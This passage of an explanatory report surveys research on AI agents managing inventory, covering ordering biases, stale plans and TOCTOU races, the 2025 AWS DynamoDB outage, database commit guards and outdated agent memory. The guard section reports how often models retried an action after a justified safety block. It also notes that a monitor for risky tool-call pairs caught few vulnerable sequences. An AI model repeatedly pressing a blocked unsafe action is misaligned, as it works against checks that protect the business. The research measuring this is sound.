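In one InventoryBench problem, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on the way. Gemini treated the overdue shipments from periods 1, 3 and 4 as lost, cut the count to 390 and ordered 210 units. When Gemini could only supply forecasts, it could change the expected demand and lead time, but not the formula's count of units on order. This probably explains much of the drop from 0.385 to 0.241.

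The advantage varies between models. GPT-5 Mini, working alone, scored only about 0.18 when orders were lost, barely above the formula. The comparison shows the weakness of a formula that has no rule for lost orders. A shop could add one with a few lines of code that remove overdue orders from the count.

### Why the model responds too little to costs

How much stock to keep depends on what a shortage costs compared with a surplus. The formula works this out from a ratio:

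Critical ratio = p / (p + h)

p is the profit on a sale and h is the cost of holding a unit for one period. If the two are equal, the ratio is 0.5 and z is 0, so the formula keeps no safety stock. If the profit is 19 times the holding cost, the ratio is 0.95 and z is about 1.65. In the shop, the same change in z would move the reorder point from 80 to 97.

Baek and colleagues measured how often each method ended a period with stock left over. As the ratio rose from 0.5 to 0.95, this share rose from 47% to 60% for the formula, but only from 74% to 76% for Gemini alone, so Gemini kept plenty of stock whether or not shortages were expensive. The combinations fell in between, and they responded less when the model made the final choice. Grok alone responded more than Gemini alone, but less than the formula.

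Under stable demand with a four-period delay, Gemini alone scored slightly below the formula (0.842 against 0.876) when a missed sale cost 19 times as much as holding a unit, but far below it (0.015 against 0.519) when the two costs were equal. This is probably because the formula calculates its order from the costs, whereas a model can output an order that only sounds sensible, even when its reasoning mentions the costs.

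### Anchoring, demand chasing and order amplification

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B for ordering biases that psychologists have found in people. The five simulated settings ranged from a single shop to a network of warehouses.

To measure anchoring, they used the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock for one period and leftovers become worthless. Each model played 20 rounds. When the profit margin is high, the best order is above average demand, but people tend to stay too close to the average. The benchmark describes this with

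q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ)

where q is the actual order, μ is average demand and q* is the best order. An α of 0 means no anchoring, and an α of 1 means the order simply equals average demand. If average demand is 100 and the best order is 150, for example, an order of 120 gives an α of 0.6.

GPT-4o scored between 0.925 and 1, so it hardly moved from the average. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so it adjusted in the wrong direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. Prompting Qwen to reason more slowly and reflectively cut its score from 0.7 to 0.255. Anchoring would also help explain why the models in InventoryBench responded so little to costs, although those models were newer and nobody measured their α.

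Demand chasing means ordering more after a busy period and less after a slow one, even when demand in one period is independent of demand in the next. Zhao and colleagues measured it as the correlation between each order and the previous period's demand, which should be zero. The models chased demand much less than people do. This seems at odds with Gemini's false alarm in InventoryBench, but the prompt there includes an instruction to record lasting shifts in demand, which may encourage the model to find them.

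The models were tested for order amplification in the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a producer each order from the next firm along. Amplification was measured as the ratio of the variation in demand at one firm to that at the firm nearer the customer. All five models amplified the variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had shown no anchoring, amplified it most, with ratios of 19 and 29. Sharing information between the firms cut Qwen's ratios from 14 to 4 and from 23 to 11. A later section explains how this amplification builds up along a supply chain.

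The models also failed in different ways on the same task. When delivery times varied, Qwen held nearly seven times average demand in stock and still ran out in 26% of periods. DeepSeek-V3 held less than twice average demand and ran out in 54%. A limit on order size would help with Qwen's excess stock but not with DeepSeek's shortages. These 2025 results come from models that have since been replaced, so the exact figures matter less than the method of checking a model for each bias before giving it a purchasing budget.

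### Newer models recognise the change but misjudge the response

InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* is open to new entries, but the ten public results that Liu and colleagues compared in September 2026 still came from the formula and the original three models. These results therefore don't directly show how the strongest current models perform.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested newer models in another simulation. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed an electronics importer for 26 weeks in each of 50 scenarios. Port congestion, failing suppliers, demand shifts and other problems showed up only through signs such as waiting times and sales. Each week the model had to write down its reasoning before ordering, so the researchers could distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a wrong order.

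The models identified between 84% and 88% of the problems, on average within half a week, but their results differed widely. A score of 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign. A score of 1 matches a statistical policy that sees the same signs and also knows the simulation's true probabilities, which makes it a high standard. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.49. Grok 4.5 averaged −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23, so on average they did worse than the simple rule, which did not know those probabilities.

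An agent's correct explanation of a shift is weak evidence that it will order the right amount. In one scenario, Claude correctly identified a blocked port but kept counting the 104 units stuck behind it as usable stock. It ordered nothing even after two weeks with an empty warehouse. In another, DeepSeek recognised a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, although customers were buying only about 20 a week.

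In *AutoVend* (2026), five agents ran 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days, and four of them did worse than a rule-based inventory system.

### Letting the formula compute the order

Language models are better at detecting changes than at computing quantities, so several researchers have stopped using them to set order quantities. SabreAgent, built by a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses a language model only before ordering begins. DeepSeek-V4-Flash drew up a seasonal curve for each H&M product and proposed ordering rules, which software tested on separate simulated problems. Only one of 52 proposals contributed to the final rule. Once ordering began, forecasting and optimisation code placed every order.

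SabreAgent scored 0.631 on InventoryBench, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier method, and led in every setting. The code scored 0.618 without the model's contributions, so most of the gain came from better mathematics. Liu and colleagues also tried letting the model adjust each order within limits. This lowered the score by 0.030 on H&M products with a four-period delay and raised it by 0.010 with lost orders. The other effects were too small to distinguish from chance. The team had seen some summary results from the test problems during development. The code also relies on deliveries being free in the benchmark, so a shop that pays a fee per order should not expect the same gain.

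In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), models similarly write a reusable ordering algorithm from a full mathematical description of the problem. A small shop rarely has such a description. Its owner may know that the supplier is "usually quick" but never have written down a lead time.

Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, propose that a model get these facts by questioning the manager. It fills in a table of 12 items, including demand, lead time, storage capacity and whether customers wait when the product is out of stock. If two answers conflict, it asks again. A solver then computes the ordering policy, and another model explains it in plain language.

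In 70 simulated businesses, this system's costs were on average 32.1% lower than GPT-4o's, and it did better in 68 of them. A model trained on 1,184 replies from 66 people imitated the managers, including their vague and inconsistent answers. GPT-4o did not improve significantly when it received all the correct figures directly, so its main problem was calculation rather than the conversation. In one case, it acknowledged a storage limit of 80 units, then advised reordering when stock fell to 89 to bring it up to 80.

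The evidence supports using a solver, but the comparison gave the solver an advantage, because GPT-4o is an old model and had no solver or other calculation tool. A current agent that can write and run code might compute a good policy itself. The simulated conditions also stayed fixed within each business, so the study shows how to find the right reorder point once, but not how to notice when one like the shop's 97, which was correct when first calculated, has gone out of date.

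For a trigger-driven agent, a useful extension would let the model propose new inputs to the formula when something changes. The model could read an email about slower deliveries and change the lead time from 4 days to 7, and the formula would then return 162. The model should also be able to mark an order as lost, which the forecasting method in InventoryBench did not allow. In InventoryBench's classroom experiment, covered in a later section, people improved on the model's orders by making the final decision themselves.

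A solver does not protect against a wrong input. If the model misreads "4–5 days" as 45 days, the formula correctly computes a reorder point of 955. The agent then places five orders of 200 units before the total stock on hand and on order exceeds 955. The shop could prevent this with a line of code that rejects any lead time above, say, 14 days until the owner confirms it.

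## Acting on a plan after the situation has changed

Time passes between when an agent reads the facts and when it acts on them, because it has to work out what to do and may have to wait for an answer. A plan is stale if it was valid when the agent made it but the facts it relied on changed before the agent carried it out.

### Approved at 09:00, sent at 09:05

Suppose the shop's owner decides to approve each order after all. Just before nine, the agent reads the supplier's catalogue, which lists the product in single units, and drafts an order for 200. The owner approves it at 09:00. At 09:03 the supplier switches to selling in cases of 12, as described earlier, and at 09:05 the harness sends the approved order. The shop has bought 200 cases, enough for 120 days.

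The owner read the order properly, and it was correct at the time. But approval given at 09:00 can't protect against a change at 09:03. Computer scientists call this problem "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). A database can often avoid it by locking a record until a transaction is finished. An agent usually can't, because its facts come from several systems and it may wait hours for a reply. The shop, for example, can't lock its supplier's catalogue while the owner reads a message.

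Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in everyday agent work. Their test set, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in banking, travel, office software and Slack. They labelled 56 of these vulnerable, meaning that one step reads something, such as a calendar, and a later step assumes it hasn't changed. This count shows how many tasks leave room for an error, but it doesn't measure how often errors occur.

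They then tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. The third defence merged the two calls into one tool, which removed the model's reasoning step between them. With all three in place, the average gap between the calls shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Merging calls makes a chance change between them much less likely, but it can't remove the gap when a person has to respond before the second call.

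Agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots have a longer gap between observation and action. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.51 seconds on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. In that time, a dialog box can open over the button the agent is about to click. The researchers added a small model that watches the screen continuously. It interrupts the main model when a new event makes the main model's reasoning obsolete, and it cancels a click if the target has gone. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, this raised a large model's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. On 100 desktop tasks, success stayed about the same, but the agent wasted less time. A screen watcher can't detect changes that don't appear on screen, such as a change in the supplier's database.

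### How AWS deleted its own addresses

In October 2025 a stale plan disrupted a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The automation at fault didn't use a language model, but it had the same weakness as the shop's order. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in DNS, the internet's address directory, and receives the address of a load balancer, which passes requests to the servers behind it. The load balancers change all the time, so AWS automated the DNS updates. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans to DNS independently, so that updates continue if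 one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

On the night of October 19, in the Northern Virginia region, events went as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was new enough and began to apply it, but it ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
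3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its freshness check was itself out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the active one. Every address for DynamoDB's main regional name disappeared with it.

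The DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained the delay in a conference talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors use a lock to take turns, and one that fails to get the lock waits before trying again. Each Enactor normally fails some of the time, but that night one failed several times in a row and fell much further behind than the designers had ever considered.

The lock worked as intended, allowing each update only if the Enactor still held the lock at that moment. This guaranteed that the right program was writing, but not that its plan was still the newest, because AWS checked the plan's freshness separately rather than at the moment of writing.

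The Planner and the Enactors kept running, but the next plan couldn't repair the damage because every update also had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, in case an engineer wanted to go back to it. The active plan had been deleted, so there was nothing to point to, and the code rejected the whole update. Engineers had to fix DNS by hand. According to Howard, many of their repair tools didn't work because they relied on the Enactor. A lookup of the missing address returned a success code and an empty answer instead of an error.

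### Why two hours of missing addresses became a 14-hour disruption

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. By 12:38 a.m. engineers had traced the outage to DNS, and by 2:25 they had restored the records. Customers could reconnect by 2:40, once the empty answers stored on their own systems had expired. The overall disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually ran out. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them across the whole region at once. This took so long that renewals timed out before they finished, which added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 engineers limited incoming requests and restarted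 selected machines, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.

New servers could then start, but the system that connects them to the network had a large backlog, so some went into service before their network settings arrived. Automatic health checks on the load balancers failed for these servers, then passed, then failed again. Each failure took working equipment out of service, and the extra load slowed the health checks. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which returned the healthy equipment to service.

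The health checks and the delayed Enactor went wrong in a similar way. A server that fails a check because its network settings are ten minutes late isn't broken, and it may be working by the time the automation removes it.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and undertook to fix the fault, and to add protection against wrong plans, before turning them on again. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, a limit on incoming work based on the length of the queue, and a new test of the EC2 recovery process. (A later section covers rate limits in general.)

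Howard said that engineers had validated the fix by October 22 and that the automation was running again in every region by October 28. Ordinary tests were little help because one might run a million times without reproducing the same unlucky timing, so the team built a mathematical model of the states the system could reach. The model showed that the original design was correct, but that the code had come to differ from it in small details over the years.

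### Thinking longer makes the facts older

A language model can fall behind because of the time it spends thinking, much as AWS's Enactor fell behind while waiting for a lock. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated smartphone with apps for tasks such as email, messaging, shopping and booking taxis. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so new events can arrive before it finishes reasoning.

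One group of tasks, Adaptability, requires the agent to change course after an event. For example, a friend who was going to view a property with the user suggests a different time, and the agent has to update the calendar. Another group, Time, has deadlines. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab and must order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A checking program compares every change the agent makes with a list of the correct changes.

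GPT-5 was tested on three reasoning settings. The first column of results covers long series of changes with no special time pressure.

| GPT-5 setting | Long tasks | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

More reasoning helped the model respond to changes but made it miss its deadlines. When the clock was stopped while the models were thinking, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting rose from 0% to 34.4% on the Time tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore accounted for much of GPT-5's failure, but both models still failed most of the tasks without the delay. This may be partly because the harness could only do one thing at a time, while some tasks called for several actions within a short period.

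These models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The trade-off will remain as long as better reasoning takes more time. A designer can reduce the trade-off by using a fast model for routine steps and a slow one for hard decisions. The agent can also read the critical facts after it has finished reasoning. If the shop's agent has to compare three suppliers, it should look up the pack size again after the comparison.

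### News that arrives in the middle of the work

Rereading helps only if the agent responds correctly to what it finds. A late message might overturn the plan, repeat something the agent already knows, or describe a situation that no longer exists. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a main agent that hands parts of a job to subagents and keeps working while they run. Its 200 tasks cover eight situations. In one, a report of an older offer arrives after the agent has negotiated a price of $42 and saved the agreement, and the agent should leave the agreement unchanged.

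Each task has one key message, and each response receives a score from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × (P + Q) / 2

Q measures whether the final result is right, from 0 to 1. P measures how the agent reached that result: whether it made the necessary changes, preserved work that was still valid, avoided prohibited actions and checked the result. An agent that sends a payment twice and later gets the money back can earn full marks for Q but loses marks for P.

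Nine agents scored between 19.2 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 45.1 (Claude Sonnet 5). Programs written with knowledge of the right response scored above 96 on the same events, so the tasks were solvable. The nine didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

The average was lowest, at 8.6, when the agent received the same report twice. This would happen to the shop's agent if the supplier's confirmation arrived a second time. If the agent recorded another 200 units on order, those units would block later purchases, just as a lost shipment does. The average was 12.2 when a subagent failed and the main agent had to redo only the subagent's part. Agents did better, averaging 40.2, when old reports contradicted newer information. The type of situation doesn't explain all of these differences, because the tasks also differed and an agent that finished before the key message arrived got a zero.

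Zeng and colleagues also tried delivering all the reports together once every subagent had finished. All nine agents completed slightly more tasks this way, averaging 29.7% compared with 26.0%. Waiting gives the agent more complete information, but it can't fully solve the problem because the early reports get older while the agent waits.

Instructing three agents to rebuild their remaining plans after every message raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. Nobody checked whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so they may not have followed the instruction, or the new plans may have been no better than the old ones. Either way, telling a model to watch for changes is a weak safeguard for an important action.

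### Three commit guards

A commit guard is a software check that runs at the moment an action takes effect and blocks the action if a stated condition no longer holds. The check and the action form a single operation, so nothing can change between them.

It is hard to choose which condition should make a guard block an action. A guard can block if anything in the system has changed, only if the relevant record's version number has changed, or only if a fact that makes the action safe is no longer true. The three guards would behave as follows for the shop's order, approved at 09:00.

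| Change before 09:05 | Block on any change | Block if the catalogue entry's version changed | Block if the pack size is no longer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer buys one unit | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake in the entry | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| The supplier switches to cases of 12 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

The first guard would often be a nuisance. The shop makes about one sale every half hour, so with a five-minute wait, a sale would interrupt about one order in six. The second guard ignores sales but still stops an order over a spelling mistake. The third stops only the order that would go wrong, provided someone thought to include the pack size.

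*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same distinction with an agent that has proposed a refund of £80 under a limit of £100. If the limit falls to £90, the record has a new version but the refund is still allowed. If the limit falls to £50, or a colleague has already paid the refund, the agent must not go ahead. The paper's software lists the conditions behind each pending action and, when something changes, rechecks only those that the change could affect. It then keeps the action, updates minor details such as the customer's name, has the agent plan again, or blocks the action.

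The researchers' tests included a purchasing task with a budget and an approved supplier. Replanning after every version change prevented all the invalid actions but also discarded all 84,000 plans that were still valid. The researchers' own software made the right decision in all 210,000 runs, but those runs repeated only 15 cases, and a programmer had written out every condition in advance. The result shows that the method works when the list of conditions is complete, but not that a shop could write such a list.

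### What the guards prevented and what they cost

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a test system called ShiftGuard to compare the three guards on a real database. ShiftGuard has 16 operations from computer administration, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and giving a user a new role. In the main test, a script made a change between the check and the action. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

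| Protection | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Block on any change | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Block if the record's version changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Block if the safety condition fails | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The second row describes AWS's mistake. A separate check did not help at all when the change came just after it. In another test, where changes came at random times, the same check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, because only a fraction of a millisecond passed between the check and the write. A shop might never see such a failure with so short a gap, but a company that makes millions of updates eventually will. If the check comes five minutes before the action, even a shop will have many chances for conditions to change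 in between.

All three guards prevented every unsafe write in the scripted test, so they differed only in how much useful work they let through. In the last column, a task counts as complete if the final state is correct, even when the other program produced it, which is why the safety condition could score higher than no protection. In the remaining cases, the guard mostly prevented unsafe writes by blocking them. The percentages depend on the mix of harmful and harmless changes that the researchers chose, so they can't be used to predict how often either kind occurs in a business.

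The cost of the check itself was negligible. The safety condition took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.10 for the version number.

At AWS, a suitable safety condition would have made the Enactor check, in the same transaction that changed the address, that its plan was newer than the active one. The clean-up also needed to check that the plan it was about to delete was not in use.

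### What the model should not supply

A version guard needs the version number of the data the agent saw. Zheng and colleagues found that no unsafe write got through when the harness recorded this number as the agent read the data, but 4.9% of decisions resulted in an unsafe write when the model wrote the number into its own request.

A guard that compares version numbers can fail if the model miscopies the number. For example, the agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its request, and another program then raises the real version to 18. The two numbers match, so the guard allows the action even though the agent's information is out of date. Phi-4-mini miscopied the number in 43.7% of its requests, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models almost always copied it correctly and had few or no such failures. A harness can copy the number correctly every time,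 so there is no reason to have a model do it.

The models' stated confidence was no use as a warning either, because it was close to guessing at telling safe actions from unsafe ones (AUC 0.40 to 0.57). About 87% of the proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands. A better model would probably not change this much, because the relevant event happens after the model has finished reading. The shop's agent, for example, has good reason to be confident about the pack size at 09:00.

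The main tests used models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion, gave similar results. The races were scripted or randomly generated, not taken from a working company. These limits matter more for the 4.9% figure than for the comparison of guards, because a database applies a condition the same way whichever model sent the request.

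### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The safety condition worked perfectly on the dangers it covered. Zheng and colleagues also prepared five dangers outside the stated conditions:

- Another job started using a file that the agent was about to delete.
- The approval for a new user role expired.
- Someone else released a newer version of the same data.
- Another program had already begun changing the same password or key.
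- The computing quota ran out before the agent added more capacity.

The guard let all five through in every one of 20 trials each.

The cruder guards did better here. Both the version guard and the guard against any change stopped the three dangers that altered the record itself. They missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota because that information was in other tables, which neither guard checked. So a version number gives some protection against changes that nobody foresaw, while a safety condition gives none, but the version number also causes many needless blocks.

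The shop could combine them. If the pack size, price and delivery date are unchanged, and the catalogue entry has changed only in a field the owner has marked as harmless, such as the photo, the order goes ahead. If another field has changed, such as the product's shelf life, the agent rereads the entry and makes a new plan. Lyu and colleagues similarly recommend that the software replan or block when an input has changed and no exact test exists for it.

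Adding a missing condition may also not be enough, because the data it checks can change before the software acts. To protect the file that another job had started to use, Zheng and colleagues made the deletion check the list of users first. This worked if the new user was already on the list. If the other program was adding the new user at the same moment, the check read an earlier state of the list, and all 100 deletions were unsafe. Unsafe deletions fell to zero only when both programs had to take the same lock before proceeding. Similarly, when the software checked permissions in a separate service before writing, 9.1% of writes in the scripted test were unsafe, because someone could withdraw the permission in between.

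### After a block

An agent may retry a blocked action because its task is still unfinished. Zheng and colleagues gave the models four different messages after a justified block, so any repeat of the action would have been unsafe.

| What the message contained | Models that tried the same action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
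| A safety condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

The guard would have stopped the repeats too, but each one wastes time and money. The shop's agent therefore needs a message such as "The pack size is now 12, and this order assumes 1" rather than "The catalogue entry has changed", so that it knows what to fix. It can then order 17 cases, or 204 units. That is a new order, so the agent has to ask the owner again if the earlier approval covered only the old one.

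A block also differs from a request that gets no reply, because without a reply the agent doesn't know whether the supplier accepted the order. The section on undoing actions covers this problem.

### When the other side cannot check

The database in ShiftGuard could test a condition and write the result in one operation. The shop's order takes effect on the supplier's server, which may not support this. If the order form has a field for the pack size or a maximum total price, the agent should fill it in so that the supplier's software can reject an order that no longer matches. Otherwise, the harness can only reread the catalogue immediately before sending the order, which shortens the time in which a change could go unnoticed from five minutes to perhaps a second.

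Approvals can also have an expiry time. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied how long an approval stays valid in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that distributes computing jobs. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight simulation steps later, because the systems had changed through normal operation, without any interference.

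Their remedy estimates how long each approval will last:

Lifetime = distance from the limit / recent change per step

Suppose the shop has 117 units and the owner approves waiting to reorder. The stock is 20 units above the reorder point and falls by about 20 a day, so the approval is good for one day. In a heatwave, with sales of 40 a day, it would last half a day. When an approval is older than its estimated lifetime, the software discards it and uses a safe default.

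With this rule, the share of approvals that were no longer valid when used fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from using fewer approvals, since a stricter rule also rejects some that are still valid. The approvals in this test came from a program that always judged the current state correctly, so a language model that gives wrong approvals would do worse.

The estimate works for quantities that drift towards a limit, such as stock, temperature or a budget. But a pack size can stay at 1 for years and then change to 12 without warning. For facts like this, a short fixed lifetime makes an error less likely, but only a check at the moment of sending will catch the change.

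## Memory and standing instructions that go out of date

An agent can also store a fact in one run and act on it in another, weeks after the fact went out of date. A language model keeps nothing between runs by itself, so when a sale triggers the shop's agent on Wednesday, the model's only information about Tuesday is in the text the harness gives it. The context window limits how much text the model can process at once, so the harness of a long-running agent has to drop, shorten or store older text and choose what to bring back.

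### What the shop's agent carries from run to run

In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues say that an agent carries open commitments, permissions, credentials and trigger conditions between runs, as well as notes. The shop's agent has all of these, and each was correct when someone wrote it.

| What carries over | Example from the shop | What goes wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Open orders | "200 on order, due Saturday" | The entry drops out of the agent's text |
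| Notes | "The supplier delivers in 4 days" | The supplier slows to 7 days |
| Instructions | "Order 400 at a time for Christmas" | January comes and nobody withdraws it |
| Permissions | A higher spending limit for the same season | The limit stays high in spring |
| Trigger | "Start at 97 or fewer" | The owner decides to stop selling the product |

An open order can disappear from the agent's context when the harness cuts off old text, or lose its details when the harness replaces that text with a summary. The summary "Ordered from the supplier this week", for example, omits the product and the number of units. If the agent orders again on Wednesday, the two deliveries arrive on Saturday and Sunday, and the shelf holds nearly 400 units, or about 20 days of sales.

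An old note causes trouble when the agent retrieves it instead of newer information. Many memory tools fetch the stored text that most resembles the current question. If the agent asks how long delivery takes, the note "The supplier delivers in 4 days" matches closely. A recent email saying "our driver now covers two regions" matters more but matches poorly. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it "retrieves more strongly". The shop would then keep reordering when stock falls to 97 and miss about 43 sales before each delivery, as in the earlier example of a 7-day lead time.

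The Christmas instruction is harmful because it has no end date. In January, sales fall back to 20 units a day, so 400 units take 20 days to sell. If the product keeps for two weeks, the shop can sell at most 280 of each 400 before they spoil.

The trigger can also stay active after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the owner marks the product down to clear the shelf. The owner now wants stock to fall, but at a count of 97 the trigger still fires and the agent buys 200 more. The stock record is accurate, the login works and the model follows its instructions. The harness allows the purchase because the agent's permissions cover it, and they don't change when the owner's plans do.

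### How the STALE benchmark works

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice, without being told, that a remembered fact no longer holds. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, then months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should take the injury into account.

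The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which language models drafted and human experts reviewed and edited. The researchers placed the old and new messages among unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. Some changes concern the same fact as the old message, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. Others are indirect, like the broken leg. For the shop, an email announcing Friday deliveries would update the lead time directly, while an email about a warehouse moving to another city would do so indirectly.

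Each scenario comes with three requests:

- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- A request that depends on the current situation without mentioning it, such as a commute plan for this week.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses, averaged over direct and indirect changes. The first three systems are plain models that received the conversation history as text. LightMem is a memory tool, and CUPMEM is a prototype that Chao and colleagues built. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model that scored 8.7% overall without either.

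| System | Direct question | Request assuming the old fact | Request depending on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date, but in most cases it still accepted the fact when a request assumed it was true. This is a bad sign for standing instructions, because they supply the same premises at every run. If the shop's instructions include "reorder when stock is low, allowing four days for delivery", the agent will keep receiving the four-day lead time after the actual delivery time changes. Indirect changes were also harder for Gemini, which scored 69% on the direct question for these, compared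 with 92% for changes to the same fact.

### Why finding the new fact is not enough

Chao and colleagues found that when a request assumed the old fact, the memory tool LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those. Failure to find the newer message therefore doesn't explain most of the wrong answers. The old evidence came first in the list 84.5% of the time.

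The failure started when LightMem stored the new message. In 60.5% of cases, the three most similar entries it retrieved included the outdated one, but it marked only 3.3% of these outdated entries for change. Both the old and new facts then stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

When new information arrives, CUPMEM has a language model decide whether each related memory should stay active, become history, be replaced or be marked unknown. It also searches categories that the change could affect indirectly, so a broken leg leads it to check the entry on commuting. The model that answers later requests may rely only on active entries. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0% and helped most with requests that assumed the old fact.

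CUPMEM was much weaker at using the new fact unprompted, scoring 37.5% against Gemini's 63.0%. An agent could correctly discard the old 4-day lead time and still fail to plan for the new 7-day one. Chao and colleagues designed the benchmark and the prototype, although they fixed CUPMEM's categories before the evaluation and kept them separate from those used to generate the scenarios.

The scores don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of how a current agent would do. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a dry heatwave. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives there, but the user might be on holiday. Discarding a memory on thin evidence is also a mistake, as when a shop changes its lead time because of one late truck.

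### What researchers rarely test

STALE covers facts about a user's life, but it doesn't test whether an agent still has the authority to act or whether its trigger still serves a purpose. Ding and colleagues looked for work on these questions in 435 publications and found that researchers concentrate on how agents accumulate and retrieve information, and pay less attention to how to govern, repair or discard it.

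They describe each stored item by six properties:

- Authority: what allows the item to influence an action.
- Scope: which users, tasks, tools or times it applies to.
- Mutability: whether someone can revise it, replace it or let it fade.
- Provenance: where it came from and when.
- Recoverability: whether someone can reverse its effects.
- Actionability: whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act.

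Under this scheme, a trigger is a stored item like any other, so the shop's "start at 97 or fewer" should come with a record of who set it, which product it covers and when it expires. In practice it is often a single line on a settings page. An agent could recall that line perfectly and still buy stock the owner no longer wants, so a test of recall would miss the fault.

Ding and colleagues argue that existing evaluations can't score this kind of control, and they propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol to do so. It feeds an agent a stream of events, then inspects the agent's stored state to check whether a deletion or correction took effect everywhere it should have. The protocol is a pilot, and it mainly shows which of these properties current memory tools fail to expose. It doesn't measure how often lapsed authority causes problems in working businesses.

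### An AI-run café and an AI-run shop

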